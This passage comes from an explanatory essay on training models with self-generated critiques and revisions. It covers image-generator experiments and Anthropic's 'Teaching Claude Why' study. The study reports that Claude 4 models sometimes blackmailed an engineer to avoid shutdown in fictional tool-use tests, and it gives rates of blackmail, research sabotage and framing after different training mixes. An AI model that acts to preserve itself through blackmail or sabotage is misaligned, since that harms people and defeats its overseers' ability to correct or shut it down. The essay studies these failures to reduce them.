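Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test of verification, using the newer Qwen-Image-2.1 and keeping all other settings the same. After 150 updates, the GenEval2 score had risen from 13.45 to 37.94 without verification and from 13.27 to 39.37 with it, so the gain without verification was about 94% as large. The unverified run was ahead after 100 and 140 updates. This comparison used only one run of each kind, and the final scores of three verified runs had a standard deviation of 0.89 points, so the final gap of 1.43 points could easily be chance.

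This is good evidence that training on unverified corrections can work for goals other than harmlessness. Unlike Anthropic, though, the researchers protected good pictures by leaving a picture out of training if the critic found nothing wrong with it.

To measure what the critiques contributed, the researchers ran another control that replaced them with a general prompt-improving tool that had no access to the picture. The final score was 32.39, compared with 39.37 for the verified critiques. Generic rewriting achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from verified critiques.

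Wu and colleagues tried a method closer to Anthropic's supervised stage, but it failed. They fine-tuned the generator directly on corrected pictures that had passed verification. On 100 development prompts, the share of pictures that met every requirement fell from 28% to 11% after 50 updates, and to 3% after 20 updates at a higher learning rate. In a run that trained the generator on the teacher's predictions instead, the share rose from 28% to 34%.

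A correction can therefore pass a check and still not be useful for training. The problem was probably the way the model learned from the pictures, since corrections from the same process helped when they guided a teacher. The researchers suspect that direct fine-tuning needs more careful regularisation and choice of prompts. They tried only a few settings, and language models don't generally collapse when developers fine-tune them on finished answers.

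Corrections can also pass on unintended habits. The instructions to the critic favoured natural light and moderate contrast, and one worked example of a rewritten request added a plain background. Some of the trained model's pictures have muted colours, and many have plain, pale backgrounds. Counting the sinks would not reveal these habits, just as checking Zhang's revisions for harm would not have revealed the emojis.

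### From red-team prompts to other situations

A model could learn to answer hostile questions well and still behave badly in different situations. Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models, released in 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the data used to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chat without software tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for conversation. But in fictional tests where Claude 4 models used tools and pursued a goal, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

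The researchers considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that it was caused mainly by gaps in the safety training. In situations the training didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in a dramatic story.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of answers and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

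| Further training | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct in every answer | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, answered with ethical instructions in view | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |
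| Advice to users facing dilemmas, with the final rewrite | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The 15% result suggests that screening answers for bad conduct has limited benefit. An AI judge had screened those answers so that none showed the assistant giving in to temptation, yet training on them helped only a little. Selecting answers by preference model score worked even worse. When the researchers gave the model instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules as it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training, the answers more often explained why the bad option was wrong. A filter for bad conduct alone would rate both kinds of answer equally.

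In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure. It explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

Claude wrote the advice in two stages. It first answered under instructions to follow its constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. The rewrite accounted for nearly all of the drop in misbehaviour, since training on the first versions left the rate at 19%, close to where it started.

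The rewrite step is derived from the 2022 revision step. Sonnet 4 wrote the text, trained on it without seeing the instructions, and improved. The published steps include no check after the rewrite. But the section of the constitution was always relevant to the case, whereas Anthropic drew its principles at random in 2022. The first versions were also reasonable advice, so the rewrite added better explanations, while the 2022 revisions mostly removed harmful content.

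The two successful kinds of training had different effects outside the three tests. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in that audit, even though its training looked much less like the tests. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on dilemmas like the tests risky because it can stop a test from detecting a problem without removing the problem.

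More varied training data also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate background instructions to existing reinforcement learning exercises with harmful chat requests. The user's request stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering it, but the model still improved faster on the fictional tests.

What a model learns from example answers also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of the models' values before fine-tuning them on example answers. Two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if the earlier documents described different specifications. Good revisions may therefore not determine which principle a model learns from them.

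Anthropic was still cautious seven months after it published the more encouraging results on advice. In its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor Lindsey's statement tests the 2022 recipe. Kutasov and colleagues started from far more capable models and used carefully designed dilemmas, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. They matter here because crowdworkers judged SL-CAI in conversations much like the hostile prompts in its training data, so its lower harmfulness is comparable to a model's good score on a test its developer trained it for. Bai and colleagues did not give SL-CAI tools, goals of its own or any task outside conversation, so their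 results cannot show how it would have behaved in those settings.
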